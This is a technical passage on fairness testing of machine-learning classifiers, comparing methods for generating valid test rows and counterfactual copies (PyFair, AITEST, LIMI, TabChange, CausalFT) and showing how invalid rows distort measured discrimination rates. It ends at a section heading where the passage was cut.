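A solver can perform the projection directly. The tester supplies the rules, the row and a measure of distance, and the solver finds the nearest row that satisfies every rule. For the 20-year-old teacher, the solver cannot lower education below 16, so it splits the seven missing years between age and experience. If distance is squared and measured in whole years, the nearest rows (age, education, experience) are (24, 16, 2) and (23, 16, 1). These tie, so the tester needs weights or a fixed preference to choose between them. If the age has to stay at 20, the solver reports that no valid row exists. The solver may be slow when there are many either-or rules.

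PyFair, the tool described in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, uses a solver to look for discriminatory pairs instead of repairing rows. It builds a double network from two copies of the model. Both copies receive the same unprotected values, but each has its own protected values, and the double network outputs 1 when the two decisions differ. The search then repeats three steps:

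1. Run the double network on one input and record the conditions that decide which neurons are active.
2. Reverse one of these conditions and ask the solver for an input that meets the new set.
3. Run that input, and stop if the output is 1.

In the paper's small example, the search starts from a pair of identical rows, (0, 5) and (0, 5), where the first column is protected. In the seventh round it finds the pair (1, 2) and (0, 2), which get different decisions.

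PyFair's listed constraints are the bounds of numeric columns, the allowed values of whole-number and categorical columns, and exactly one 1 in each one-hot group. PyFair also requires the two inputs in a pair to match in every unprotected column and differ in at least one protected column. The list doesn't include rules such as the one on experience. A tester could add them to the solver's input so that the solver would never return the 20-year-old graduate with five years of experience.

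PyFair found discriminatory pairs in 15 of 17 models when it could vary two or three protected attributes at once. The successful searches took from 10 seconds to more than 11 hours. PyFair also found pairs in three models that had been retrained with other researchers' methods to reduce discrimination. Retraining had cut the share of discriminatory rows in random samples from 9.3 percent to between 1 and 2.6 percent, so a low rate in a sample does not show that a model has no discriminatory pairs.

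If PyFair searches every path through the network and finds no discriminatory pair, it has proved that none exists among the inputs it was allowed to consider. It completed this proof for two of five models that could not use the protected attribute, and timed out after 30 minutes on each of the other three. Missing rules do not weaken such a proof, because it still covers all the real people along with impossible ones. But they can cause false alarms, since a pair that PyFair finds may describe people who could not exist. A false rule can weaken the proof by excluding real people against whom the model discriminates.

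### Building only allowed combinations

Combinatorial testing constructs a small set of rows that covers many combinations of values. In a two-way set, every permitted pair of values from any two columns appears in at least one row. In 2022, Patel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in *A Combinatorial Approach to Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models*, applied this to fairness as follows:

1. Divide each numeric column into at most eight bins.
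2. Mine the data for rules about which values occur together, and keep the top ten.
3. Give the bins, categories and rules to ACTS, a program that builds the two-way set.
4. Replace each bin with a random number from within it.
5. Change the protected attributes in each row and compare the model's decisions.

Adult needed only 676 rows. This is probably close to the minimum, because its 41 countries and 16 education levels alone make 656 pairs, and each needs its own row. The number of rows that revealed discrimination ranged from 11 for a neural network to 58 for logistic regression. In 31 of those 58 rows, the decision changed only when sex and race changed together. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, 37 of 64 rows revealed discrimination by a random forest. These are high yields for such small sets, but a two-way set can miss discrimination that depends on three or more particular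 values.

ACTS enforces every rule it is given, including mined rules that only describe a pattern. In a university admissions example by Patel and colleagues, mining produces the rule that applicants from California have a score of at least 70. Enforcing this rule would remove every Californian applicant with a lower score from the test.

Bins can also be too coarse to enforce numeric rules. The bins age 20–29, education 13–16 and experience 5–9 contain the impossible 20-year-old, but also a valid person aged 29 with 13 years of education and 5 of experience. Forbidding this combination of bins would exclude real people, so a tester can allow it, check the exact numbers after the fourth step, and draw new ones from the same bins if they break the rule.

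### Sampling columns in order of dependence

Another way to avoid contradictions is to fill in the columns one at a time, with each new value depending on the earlier ones. AITEST, the 2021 tool by Saha and colleagues, learns these dependencies from data. Their example has columns for gender, age group, education, marital status, intelligence and salary.

**Column limits.** For each categorical column, AITEST records how often each value occurs. For each numeric column, it records the smallest and largest values and tries to fit five standard distributions, such as the normal and the uniform. It keeps the best fit unless a statistical test rejects it.

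**Associations.** AITEST then looks for links from a categorical column to another categorical column or to a numeric one. It measures the strength of a link between two categorical columns with Theil's U, the share of the uncertainty about one column that knowing the other removes. If education is linked to salary, for example, AITEST records the salary range and distribution for each education level.

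The user can add, change or delete any of these limits and links. If the user widens a salary range from 2,000–30,000 to 5,000–50,000, AITEST still draws from the original distribution and then rescales the results to the new range, so 16,000 becomes 27,500. When the user sets a new distribution for a column, AITEST cuts the links leading into that column. Correcting one column can therefore remove a true rule that involves it.

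AITEST builds a dependency graph in which an arrow runs from each column to any column that depends on it, and each arrow has an error score. For an arrow between two categorical columns, the error is 1 − U.

**Removing cycles.** Suppose age group affects marital status, marital status affects education, and education affects age group. This cycle leaves no column to generate first. If the U values for these three arrows are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, in that order, the last arrow has the highest error, 0.9, so AITEST deletes it. AITEST deletes only arrows that lead to columns it can also generate on their own.

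In the example, AITEST starts with gender and age group, then draws an education level from the frequencies for that combination. It samples marital status and intelligence next, and salary last. Both education and intelligence affect salary, so AITEST draws a salary from the distribution for one of them and keeps it only if it is also within the range for the other.

In a test, AITEST generated 1,000 rows for each of ten datasets. An error was a number outside the range for any category in its row. AITEST made no errors on nine datasets and six on the tenth, while two neural generators, CTGAN and TVAE, made between 16 and 970 errors per dataset. The comparison somewhat favours AITEST because the check uses the same kind of range that AITEST enforces.

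AITEST does not link numeric columns to each other, so it could easily produce the 20-year-old graduate with five years of experience. Turning age and education into categories would not solve the problem. Some 20-year-olds have five years of experience because they left school at 15, and many graduates have five years because they are older. AITEST would therefore accept the value, since it is within the range for both the age and the education level. To reject it, AITEST would need a range for each combination of age and education, and Saha and colleagues avoid such combinations because too few rows would remain in each.

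Later stages can also break the links AITEST has learned. AITEST can spread its tests across the branches of a decision tree that imitates the model, and when a branch requires a number that conflicts with a link, it ignores the link. After finding a discriminatory row, it also tries nearby values but checks them only against each column's limits. A tester who wants a guarantee should check the final rows against every rule.

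### Learning a generator from data

LIMI, the 2023 tool by Xiao and colleagues, goes further in learning from data and uses no explicit rules. It relies on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of competing neural networks. One turns lists of random numbers, called latent vectors, into rows, and the other is trained to distinguish these rows from real ones. After training, similar latent vectors usually produce similar rows.

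LIMI searches among the latent vectors for rows near the tested model's decision boundary, where a change of sex or race is most likely to change the decision. It generates a million rows, runs the model on them and keeps the latent vectors behind the confident predictions. It then fits a flat boundary, w·z + b = 0, that roughly separates the vectors for one decision from those for the other. If w has length 1, LIMI moves each vector z straight to this boundary with

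z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and z = (3, 4). Then w·z + b is 4, and z₀ is (3, 4) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8). Because the flat boundary is only approximate, LIMI also tries a point 0.3 to either side, here (0.78, 1.04) and (0.42, 0.56). It turns all three points into rows, changes the protected attribute in each and compares the decisions. It stops as soon as it finds a discriminatory row.

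In a test for sex discrimination by a neural network trained on Adult, LIMI found 86,065 discriminatory rows within the one-hour limit. The best of six earlier methods found 40,877. Across all experiments, LIMI found 9.4 times as many rows on average and was 8.7 times as fast. Its rows also looked more like the real data, scoring 81 percent for naturalness in the Adult test, while no other method scored above 64 percent. Training the GAN took 13 minutes on average.

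These results do not show how many of the rows are valid, because the naturalness score compares only single columns and pairs of columns. Rows can match the real data on both and still break a rule very often. Imagine a table about couples with three yes-or-no columns: whether the first partner works, whether the second does, and whether exactly one of them does. Suppose each partner works in half of the couples, independently of the other. Every column is then half yes and half no, and knowing the value in one column does not help you predict the value in either of the others. A generator that fills in all three at random would match every column and every pair, but half of its rows would be contradictory.

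LIMI generates its rows with CTGAN. In Stoian and colleagues' experiments without a constraint layer, between 3 and 99.9 percent of CTGAN's rows were invalid, depending on the dataset. A tester could add a constraint layer after the GAN to keep LIMI's speed while guaranteeing that every row obeys the stated rules. But the layer might move some rows away from the decision boundary, so the tester would have to run the model on the corrected rows and would probably find fewer discriminatory pairs.

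### Choosing a method

Only PyFair and RealAC need access to the tested model's internals. LIMI needs the model's confidence scores as well as its decisions. Any guarantee listed in the table covers only the rules that the tester supplies, and holds only until someone changes the generated row again.

| Method | Number of rules | Form of the rules | Access to the model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
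| Generate and reject | any, if few rows break them | anything a program can check | decisions | yes, but it may deliver no rows |
| Fixed-order repair | dozens, best with few shared columns | equations, linear inequalities, lists of permitted categories | decisions | only where a repair exists |
| Linear constraint layer | dozens | linear inequalities | decisions | yes, before rounding |
| DRL | dozens | linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" | decisions | yes, before rounding |
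| Penalty, as in RealAC | many, learned from data | strength of links between pairs of columns | gradients | only for frozen columns |
| Projection with a solver | dozens, fewer if many are either-or | numeric and logical | decisions | yes, if the solver finishes |
| PyFair | column limits, plus any the tester adds | numeric and logical | the whole network | yes, and it can prove that no discriminatory pair exists |
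| Combinatorial testing | few, ten in the experiments | logical, on categories and bins | decisions | yes for bins, no for exact numbers |
| AITEST | many, learned from data | category to category, category to number | decisions | no |
| LIMI | none stated | patterns in the data | decisions and confidence scores | no |

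## Changing a protected attribute without creating an impossible person

Changing the protected attribute can make a valid row impossible. If the tester changes only the sex of the 52-year-old husband in the Adult example, the copy describes a female husband. If the tester also changes Husband to Wife, the copy describes a married woman, but it now differs from the original in two columns.

### Two ways to build the copy

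| Column | Original | Strict flip | Adjusted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sex | Male | Female | Female |
| relationship | Husband | Husband | Wife |
| marital-status | Married-civ-spouse | Married-civ-spouse | Married-civ-spouse |
| occupation | Exec-managerial | Exec-managerial | Exec-managerial |
| hours-per-week | 45 | 45 | 45 |

A strict flip changes the protected attribute and holds every other column fixed. Most fairness testing tools work this way, including Themis, Aequitas and LIMI. Remi, the tool that Akash and colleagues built, also updates the columns that depend on the protected attribute. If a_p stands for a person's protected values and a_np for the unprotected ones, Remi builds the copy

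x′ = (a′_p, â_np), with a′_p ≠ a_p

Here â_np is the same set of unprotected values, changed only where the new protected value requires it. The pair is discriminatory if

f(x_p, x_np) ≠ f(x′_p, x′_np), where x_p ≠ x′_p and x_np ~ x′_np

The sign ~ replaces the equals sign of the strict definition and allows the unprotected values to differ only in columns that depend on the protected attribute. If there are no such columns, the two definitions are the same.

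The formula doesn't specify which columns count as dependent. Akash and colleagues call them "logically dependent" in their definition but "causally dependent" when they discuss validity, and the two descriptions can produce very different copies. For neural networks, they also admit that some dependencies may be unknown, so some of Remi's copies may be invalid.

### What each copy can reveal

A strict flip changes only the protected attribute, so a different decision shows that the model used that attribute directly. The flip needs no assumptions about how sex relates to work or family, and any two auditors will build the same copy of a record.

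The weakness of a strict flip is that the copy may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose two lenders have models for married applicants, and in both lenders' records every husband is male and every wife is female. One model approves anyone whose sex is Male, and the other approves anyone whose relationship is Husband. Both approve all the married men and refuse all the married women. A strict flip changes the first model's decision but not the second's, so the tester would find discrimination only at the first lender. An adjusted copy, which also changes the relationship to match the new sex, would reveal it at both.

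Strict flips can also miss discrimination that works through a column with no logical link to the protected attribute. Akash and colleagues give the example of a hiring program that never reads an applicant's ethnicity. It reads years of experience and college rank, where a lower rank is better, and hires anyone who meets either condition:

- college rank ≤ 5;
- years of experience − college rank > −5.

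A second program generates the applicants and adds 5 to the college rank of one ethnic group. An applicant from outside that group with a rank of 15 and 12 years of experience has a difference of −3, so the hiring program hires them. If the tester changes the ethnicity and adds 5 to the rank, the difference becomes −8 and the hiring program refuses them. Remi found 2,250 such discriminatory pairs among 30,000 applicants. A strict flip would have found none, because it changes neither rank nor experience, the hiring program's two inputs.

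However, each extra adjustment changes what the test measures. For example, suppose a credit model takes five points off every woman's score. If the tester changes a man's sex and also gives the copy an occupation more common among women, the model might add five points for the new occupation. The two scores would then match, and the test would miss the penalty.

Adjusting can also give the lender an excuse. If the tester lowers the female copy's income to a level typical of women and the model refuses her, the lender can attribute the refusal to her income. That may be true, but the tester chose the lower income because of her sex. If women earn less partly because employers discriminate, the adjustment brings that discrimination into the test and makes it look like an ordinary financial difference.

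### Logical, statistical and causal links

A column is logically linked to the protected attribute if some combinations of their values are contradictory by definition. Examples include relationship titles and the American Community Survey's column on giving birth, where every man has the code "not applicable".

Men and women differ on average in occupation and weekly hours, but a female executive who works 45 hours a week is possible. The tester can therefore leave both values unchanged without making the row invalid.

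A causal link means that changing one thing would change the other. For example, sex might affect a person's occupation through schooling, family expectations or employers' decisions. A table can show that two columns vary together, but not why they do.

The strength of the link between two attributes does not determine whether changing one alone creates a contradiction. Dahal, Kacker and colleagues measured links with mutual information, which RealAC also uses in its penalty. They found a value of 0.27 between sex and relationship in Adult, and 0.32 between sex and height in NLSB, a dataset with people's heights and weights. Sex is more strongly linked to height, but a woman can be as tall as most men, while a female Husband contradicts Adult's categories.

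A logical link can also be too weak to notice if it involves few people. Suppose a table has equal numbers of men and women, and 1 percent of people are in a category that only women can belong to. The mutual information between sex and membership is about 0.007, even though the rule has no exceptions. The category would have to cover about 13 percent of people for the mutual information to reach 0.1.

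Even logical links depend on how an organisation records its data. "Husband implies Male" is a coding convention, and same-sex couples can break it. If a form requires one husband and one wife per couple, two married women have to list one of themselves as the husband, and the row with a female husband describes a real applicant. No US state allowed same-sex couples to marry in 1994, so the convention fits Adult's 1994 data better than a lender's current records. Before enforcing this rule, a tester should count the real rows that break it and check whether they are errors.

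### What a causal adjustment requires

The formal definition of counterfactual fairness is causal. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, state it as follows, where A is the protected attribute, X the other observed values and Ŷ the model's prediction:

Pr[Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a] = Pr[Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a]

The arrow means setting A to a value. Everything that A causes changes accordingly, and everything else stays the same. The left side is the probability of prediction y for a person as they are, with the value a. The right side is the probability of y for the same person if their protected attribute had been a′. The two must be equal for every prediction y and every other value a′.

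The hiring example shows how this differs from a statistical adjustment. The average college rank is 30 in the group with the added 5, and 25 in the rest of the population. A tester who used only these averages might give the copy a rank of 30, which discards the applicant's own good rank of 15. The causal copy has a rank of 20 because it changes only the effect of ethnicity. The tester can calculate this only because the exact effect is written into the program that generates the applicants. For real people, someone has to estimate it. Dahal and colleagues object that software for building causal models makes mistakes, and that an expert often has to check and correct the result.

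Maughan and colleagues avoid the need for a causal model by using correlations, and they don't build a copy at all. They train a second model, 𝒜, to predict the protected attribute from the row. They then combine its gradient with that of the tested model, ℱ:

PS(x) = |∇𝒜(x)| · |∇ℱ(x)|

For each column, this calculation multiplies how strongly the value indicates the protected attribute by how strongly it affects the decision, then adds up the products. Suppose the strengths for sex, weekly hours and capital gain are 3, 0.5 and 0 for indicating the protected attribute, and 0, 0.4 and 2 for affecting the decision. The total is 0 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, all of it from weekly hours. The model doesn't use the sex column, but it uses weekly hours, which partly indicates sex.

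This method can't create an impossible person because it doesn't alter any rows. But it needs access to the model's gradients, and it can raise a false alarm when a correlation is not causal. Maughan and colleagues argue that it will not miss a violation if 𝒜 captures the correlations correctly and the gradients describe each column's influence well. It seems best suited to flagging decisions for a closer look, because a score of 0.2 does not identify another applicant whom the model would have treated differently.

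### How TabChange learns what to adjust

Dahal and colleagues' method, TabChange, learns the adjustments from data. It calculates the mutual information between the protected attribute and each other column. If no value is above 0.1, TabChange makes a strict flip. Otherwise, it trains a neural network to produce the copy.

The mutual information between any column and an evenly split yes-or-no column is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, so the threshold of 0.1 is roughly a seventh of the maximum. In Adult, race reaches 0.10 with native country, which is just low enough for a strict flip. Sex is above the threshold with both relationship (0.27) and marital status (0.12).

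The network has three parts. An encoder turns the row into a list of numbers, a discriminator tries to guess the protected attribute from that list, and a decoder rebuilds the row from the list and the protected attribute. Training has two goals:

- The rebuilt row should match the original. The loss is the squared error for numeric columns plus the cross-entropy for categorical ones, which is high when the decoder gives the correct category a low probability.
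- The discriminator should fail. It trains to guess the attribute, while the encoder trains to remove the information that makes guessing possible.

Training focuses on rebuilding rows for the first few rounds, then gradually increases the weight on the second goal, up to a cap. The discriminator's loss also gives more weight to rare groups, so that the discriminator cannot succeed by always predicting the most common one.

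The 52-year-old's list might still show that he is married and works as an executive, but ideally not that he is a man. During training, the decoder receives "Male" with husbands' lists and "Female" with wives' lists, so it learns to output the matching title. To create the copy, the tester encodes the man's row and gives the decoder "Female" instead of "Male".

Dahal and colleagues compare TabChange with a conditional variational autoencoder, which also encodes a row as a list of numbers and decodes it with a new protected value. The autoencoder does not try to remove the old value from the list, so when the value is changed from male to female, the decoder may receive a list that still suggests a man. Dahal and colleagues believe this conflict leads to unnecessary changes.

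However, TabChange does not separate logical links from statistical ones. Occupation and hours also help the discriminator predict a person's sex, so training encourages the encoder to remove some of that information too. When a man's sex is changed to female, the decoder fills the gap using the new sex and may produce a job or working week more typical of women. Dahal and colleagues want a male executive to keep a similar occupation when his sex changes, but the training doesn't guarantee this. They leave for future work an option that lets users choose which columns to hold fixed. Until then, a tester could copy the original occupation and hours back into the generated row and check the rules again.

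### How well TabChange performed

Dahal and colleagues tested TabChange on six real datasets and a synthetic one called Simple, which they designed to have very strong links between attributes. As a second baseline, they adapted the diffusion model TabDDPM to change a protected attribute. They judged each copy by whether it followed rules mined from the data and by its distance from the original row.

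Under their main measure, the valid counterfactual rate, a method scores on a test row if its copy passes the rules and no other method's passing copy is closer to the original. The table gives the strongest mutual information for each protected attribute, the average distance of the copies that passed, and this rate.

| Dataset and attribute | Strongest link | TabChange's method | Distance, autoencoder | Distance, TabChange | Rate, autoencoder | Rate, diffusion | Rate, TabChange |
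|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Public Coverage, sex | 0.31 | network | 2.34 | 4.52 | 97.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Adult, race | 0.10 | flip | 3.26 | 1.41 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Adult, sex | 0.27 | network | 3.47 | 2.75 | 32.8% | 4.8% | 63.9% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 0.11 | network | 5.35 | 6.66 | 11% | 85.3% | 3.8% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.02 | flip | 2.36 | 1.41 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 100% |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.01 | flip | 2.28 | 1.41 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% |
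| Credit, age | 0.04 | flip | 8.08 | 1.41 | 32% | 10.5% | 43% |
| Credit, sex | 0.04 | flip | 7.47 | 2 | 37.5% | 7.5% | 45% |
| NLSB, sex | 0.32 | network | 4.23 | 3.33 | 28.6% | 2.3% | 69.5% |
| Simple, race | 1.10 | network | 2.26 | 2.18 | 49.5% | 26.1% | 26.8% |
| Simple, sex | 0.69 | network | 2.76 | 2.64 | 32.2% | 24.7% | 44.1% |

TabChange had the highest rate in eight of the 11 cases, but five of those eight were strict flips. A strict flip changes only the protected attribute, which every method has to change, so no other result can be closer to the original, and the flip wins or ties whenever it passes the rules. TabChange's neural network came first in only three of the six cases where it was used. It also took 46 minutes to train for sex in the Adult dataset, compared with about 18 minutes for the autoencoder.

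The rate is also a poor guide to how many copies obey the rules. In every case outside the Credit data, at least 96.7 percent of TabChange's copies and 97.8 percent of the autoencoder's passed. On ACS Public Coverage, a dataset from the American Community Survey, 99.1 percent of TabChange's copies passed, but its rate was 1.5 percent because the autoencoder's copies were usually closer. The rate also depends on which methods are compared. Adding a method whose copies were always slightly closer could reduce TabChange's rate to zero, even if TabChange's copies stayed the same.

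When both race and sex changed in Adult, the diffusion model had the highest rate, 45.8 percent, compared with 30 percent for TabChange. But 38 percent of the diffusion model's copies broke a rule, while almost none of TabChange's did, so an auditor who needs valid rows would prefer TabChange here.

The distances show roughly how much each method changed. Each changed category adds 2 to the squared distance, so changing only sex and relationship in Adult gives a distance of 2. TabChange's average of 2.75 corresponds to about four changed categories, and the autoencoder's 3.47 to six. Numeric columns may account for some of this, but both methods seem to change more than sex and relationship. In ACS Public Coverage, sex is most strongly linked to the column on giving birth, and changing both gives a distance of 2. The autoencoder averaged 2.34, while TabChange averaged 4.52, which corresponds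 to about ten changed categories, so many of TabChange's copies probably had little in common with the originals, even if they were possible people.

### Why so many flips failed on the Credit data

On the 1,000-row Credit dataset, only 43 percent of strict flips of age and 45 percent of strict flips of sex satisfied the mined rules. This is surprising because neither attribute had mutual information above 0.04 with any other column. The result for age is more reliable, because the figures for sex are identical to those for changing sex and age together, including a distance of 2, which is what two flips would give.

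Many of the original rows may have failed too. Dahal and colleagues don't give a pass rate for the unaltered rows, and the mined rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested rejected roughly 12 to 15 percent of real people. A strict flip changes one column, so if the original row passed, the copy can fail only a rule that mentions that column.

With links this weak, such rules probably combine several columns, and a small table will contain many by chance. Suppose 70 percent of the people in a table are men. If five people share a combination of values, there is a 17 percent chance that all five are men (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and a mining program could record the rule that everyone with this combination is male. Credit has 20 columns, so there are 969 ways to choose three columns to go with sex, and each choice allows many combinations of values. Some of the rules might reflect real links that appear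 only when several columns are combined, but 1,000 rows are too few to tell.

The autoencoder's results also suggest that the rules favour typical rows. When it changed age, 79 percent of its copies passed, but their average distance from the originals was 8.08. Changing the category in all 14 categorical columns would produce a distance of only 5.3 (√28), so the numeric columns must have changed a lot too. Copies this different from the original person are a poor test of how a model treats that person.

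The 43 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the flips created impossible people. A tester who gets a result like this should run the unaltered rows through the same rules, then count only the rows that passed before the flip and failed after it. The tester can then read the rules those rows broke to see whether any rule describes a real impossibility.

### What CausalFT uses causal links for

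CausalFT, Du and Chen's method, uses causal links to guide the search for discriminatory rows, not to make the copy more realistic. It estimates a causal graph from the training data with LiNGAM, then picks the column with the largest estimated effect among those directly linked to the protected attribute. In the Adult dataset, it chose relationship for sex, native country for race and marital status for age.

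During the search, the two rows of a pair may differ in both the protected and the chosen column. Before counting a pair, CausalFT looks for a real row in the test data that differs from one of the two only in the protected attribute. For example, one search produced a separated man and a married woman who were otherwise identical. CausalFT then found a real married man who matched the woman in everything but sex. The model made different decisions for the married man and the married woman, and only sex could explain the difference.

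The step Du and Chen call "invalidity repair" fixes only pairs that differ in more than the protected attribute. About 24 percent of the pairs from the search had this problem, and CausalFT found a suitable real row for about 81 percent of them. The step does not check whether the values in a row contradict each other. CausalFT keeps each value within its column's limits, and Du and Chen argue that matching each generated row with a real one handles the rules between columns. But matching guarantees only that one row in the pair is real. The other is a copy with only the protected attribute changed, so a real row with the values "male" and "husband" can still be paired with one that has "female" and "husband".

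The matching also limits what the search can find. If every counted pair consists of a real test row and its strict flip, a tester could find the same pairs by flipping the sex in each of Adult's roughly 13,600 test rows. That would take little computing time and require no causal graph.

The graph is also doubtful as a basis for adjusting copies. Du and Chen report that in Adult, age affects gender through marital status, which would mean that getting married can change a person's sex. They tested the graph's stability by rebuilding it from 1,000 resampled versions of the data, and on average two graphs differed by only 1.6 links. The two other programs they tried produced less stable graphs, but the same mistake can still appear in every version of a stable graph. An error like this may do little harm when the graph only guides a search, but in a causal adjustment it could give the copy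 the wrong values.

### Deciding column by column

The main test should adjust the other columns as little as possible. For each column, the tester can ask whether a real person with the new protected value could have that column's current value.

1. **If so, hold the column.** A woman can be an executive and work 45 hours a week, so both values stay, however unusual the combination is in the data.
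2. **If not, change the value to its equivalent in the codebook.** Husband becomes Wife. If several values are possible, make a copy for each. For a 30-year-old man in the American Community Survey, the "not applicable" code for giving birth has to become yes or no, so he needs two copies. A 52-year-old man needs only one, because the code also covers women over 50.
3. **Check the columns linked to any value that changed.** Wife is consistent with Married-civ-spouse, so the Adult example needs no further changes.
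4. **Compare the copy with the original.** They should differ only in the protected attribute and the columns that the tester meant to adjust. If no valid copy exists, leave the pair out and count it separately.

For age, the tester can often avoid adjusting other attributes by choosing a new age that fits them. Under the earlier rule that experience is at most age − education − 6, someone with 13 years of education and 20 years of experience must be at least 39. If that person is 52, the tester can change the age to 40 or 65 and leave everything else the same. Changing it to 25 would also require reducing the years of experience, which a lender or employer may have a good reason to consider.

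For a change of sex in the Adult example, the decisions are:

| Columns | Main test | Separate causal test |
|---|---|---|
| relationship | change Husband to Wife | change Husband to Wife |
| marital-status | hold | adjust only if the causal model includes an effect of sex |
| occupation, workclass, hours-per-week | hold | adjust only if the causal model includes an effect of sex |
| education, education-num | hold | the same, and always change both together |
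| capital-gain, capital-loss | hold | adjust only if the causal model includes an effect of sex |
| age, race, native-country | hold | hold |
| fnlwgt | hold | hold |

The tester should also run the strict flip and record the result separately. If the decision changes for both the strict flip and the adjusted copy, the model probably uses sex directly. If it changes only for the adjusted copy, the model may be using the relationship title as a substitute for sex. If it changes only for the strict flip, the impossible combination of values may have caused the change.

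The causal test is worth adding when the audit covers indirect discrimination, as in the hiring example. Before running the model, the tester should write down each assumed effect and its size, and have someone who knows the field review them. The tester should also count the causal test's results separately, because a pair that differs in sex, occupation and income does not show which of the three changed the decision.

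## How invalid inputs inflate or hide fairness violations

Most fairness tests report the share of counterfactual pairs that get different decisions. If some pairs contain an impossible row, this share mixes the model's treatment of real people with its output on records that nobody could have. The impossible rows can raise or lower the share, and a reader cannot tell which from the share alone.

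### The arithmetic of a mixed test

A pair is valid if both of its rows are valid. Let v be the share of valid pairs in a test, r_valid the share of those pairs that are discriminatory, and r_invalid the same share among the invalid pairs. Then:

reported rate = v · r_valid + (1 − v) · r_invalid

Suppose a tester runs two lenders' models on 1,000 pairs each, of which 700 are valid and 300 invalid:

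| Discriminatory pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Among 700 valid pairs | 35 (5%) | 84 (12%) |
| Among 300 invalid pairs | 120 (40%) | 3 (1%) |
| Among all 1,000 pairs | 155 (15.5%) | 87 (8.7%) |

The invalid pairs triple model A's rate and cut model B's by more than a quarter. They also reverse the ranking, so a lender who wanted the fairer model would pick B, even though it discriminates in more than twice as many valid pairs as A.

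The error is (1 − v)(r_invalid − r_valid), which is 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 percentage points for model A. It doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so running a million pairs would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong rate, 15.5 percent.

A tester who knows v but has not separated the results can still work out limits for r_valid. If R is the reported rate, r_valid is at most R/v, which is the case where no invalid pair is discriminatory. It is at least (R − (1 − v))/v, or zero if that is negative. The table applies these limits to a reported rate of 15.5 percent:

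| Share of valid pairs | Lowest possible r_valid | Highest possible r_valid |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 15.3% | 15.5% |
| 82.8% | 0% | 18.7% |
| 70% | 0% | 22.1% |
| 43% | 0% | 36.0% |

Three of these shares are pass rates from Dahal and Kacker's tests: 99.8 percent for TabChange and 82.8 percent for the diffusion model when changing sex in Adult, and 43 percent for strict flips of age in the Credit data, where many of the mined rules may be false. On their synthetic dataset, nearly all strict flips broke a rule, so a test there would reveal almost nothing about valid pairs. If the reported rate is no higher than the share of invalid pairs, every discriminatory pair in the test could be invalid.

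Searching for discriminatory pairs can increase the share of invalid ones. For model A, 30 percent of all pairs are invalid, compared with 77 percent of the discriminatory pairs. A tool that searches near each discriminatory row would therefore start mostly from invalid rows. If it changes one column at a time, many of the new rows will keep the contradiction that made the original row invalid.

Fairness testing tools are still commonly compared by raw counts of discriminatory instances, which can favor tools that generate invalid inputs. Du and Chen describe the goal of fairness testing as finding as many of these instances as possible. A tool could get a high count by finding one contradictory input that the model handles badly and repeating the contradiction thousands of times.

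### How invalid rows cause false alarms

Training shapes a model's output on rows like those in its data, and leaves its output on other rows largely to chance. Suppose a lender approved every married applicant in its records, and that all the married men have the relationship Husband and all the married women have Wife. Two rules fit these records perfectly:

- approve everyone who is married;
- approve male husbands and female wives, and refuse any other combination.

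The two rules give the same result for every real applicant, so the data doesn't favour either one, and two networks that start from different random weights could learn different rules. A strict flip of sex reveals no discrimination under the first rule, but under the second it puts every married applicant in a discriminatory pair.

A contradiction can also cause a false alarm in a model that adds up points. Suppose a model approves anyone with at least 2 points and gives 1 point for being male, 1 for Husband and 2 for Wife. A male husband and a female wife both score 2, so the model approves both. If the tester changes only the husband's sex, the copy loses the point for being male but keeps the lower score for Husband, so it has 1 point and the model refuses it. Relationship is a proxy for sex in this model and normally cancels the direct advantage for men. The strict flip changes sex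 without changing relationship, so it produces a difference that no married couple would experience.

### How invalid rows hide discrimination

Some invalid values determine the decision regardless of the protected attribute. If a generator includes 12-year-old loan applicants and the model rejects everyone under 18, it rejects both rows in each of these pairs, and the test counts the pair as evidence of fairness.

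Very large numbers have the same effect. Suppose a model gives men an extra half point and everyone one point per $10,000 of capital gain, then approves applicants who reach a threshold. Changing someone's sex changes the decision only if the rest of their score is short of the threshold by half a point or less. Half a point is worth $5,000 of capital gain, so a generator that draws capital gains evenly from $0 to $99,999 will put at most about 5 percent of its rows in this band, whatever the other columns contain. If 12 percent of real applicants are in the band, most of them with no capital gain, the test will find less than half the true rate.

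Many of these rows would be implausible but valid, because large capital gains do occur. The formula works the same way if v is the share of plausible pairs. Clipping can also hide discrimination if it moves many rows to a bound that is high or low enough to decide the outcome.

Contradictory values can also hide discrimination. A strict flip of sex leaves the value Husband in place, so the lender that approves anyone listed as Husband approves both versions of the applicant, and the test misses the discrimination.

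### When a filter removes real people

Removing invalid pairs solves these problems only if the filter can recognise them. A filter that is too strict also removes real people, and it may remove far more from one group than from another. Suppose a test has 900 pairs based on people from a majority group and 100 based on people from a minority. All of them are valid, but the filter keeps only 90 percent of the majority pairs and 40 percent of the minority ones:

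| | Pairs before | Discriminatory before | Pairs after | Discriminatory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 36 (4%) | 810 | 32.4 (4%) |
| Minority | 100 | 30 (30%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 66 (6.6%) | 850 | 44.4 (5.2%) |

The overall rate falls because the minority's share of the pairs drops from 10 percent to 4.7 percent, while the model and each group's rate stay the same. A tester can correct this by calculating each group's rate separately and weighting it by its share of the pairs before filtering, which gives 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%.

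Weighting cannot recover the lost precision. With 100 minority pairs, the 95 percent margin of error around a rate of 30 percent is about 9 percentage points, and with 40 pairs it is about 14. Weighting also assumes that, within each group, the filter removes discriminatory pairs as often as other pairs. If the model treats unusual people worst and the filter is most likely to remove them, the minority's measured rate will fall too, and weighting by group will not reveal the drop. Detecting it requires examining the pairs that the filter removed.

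### The FairLay-ML audit

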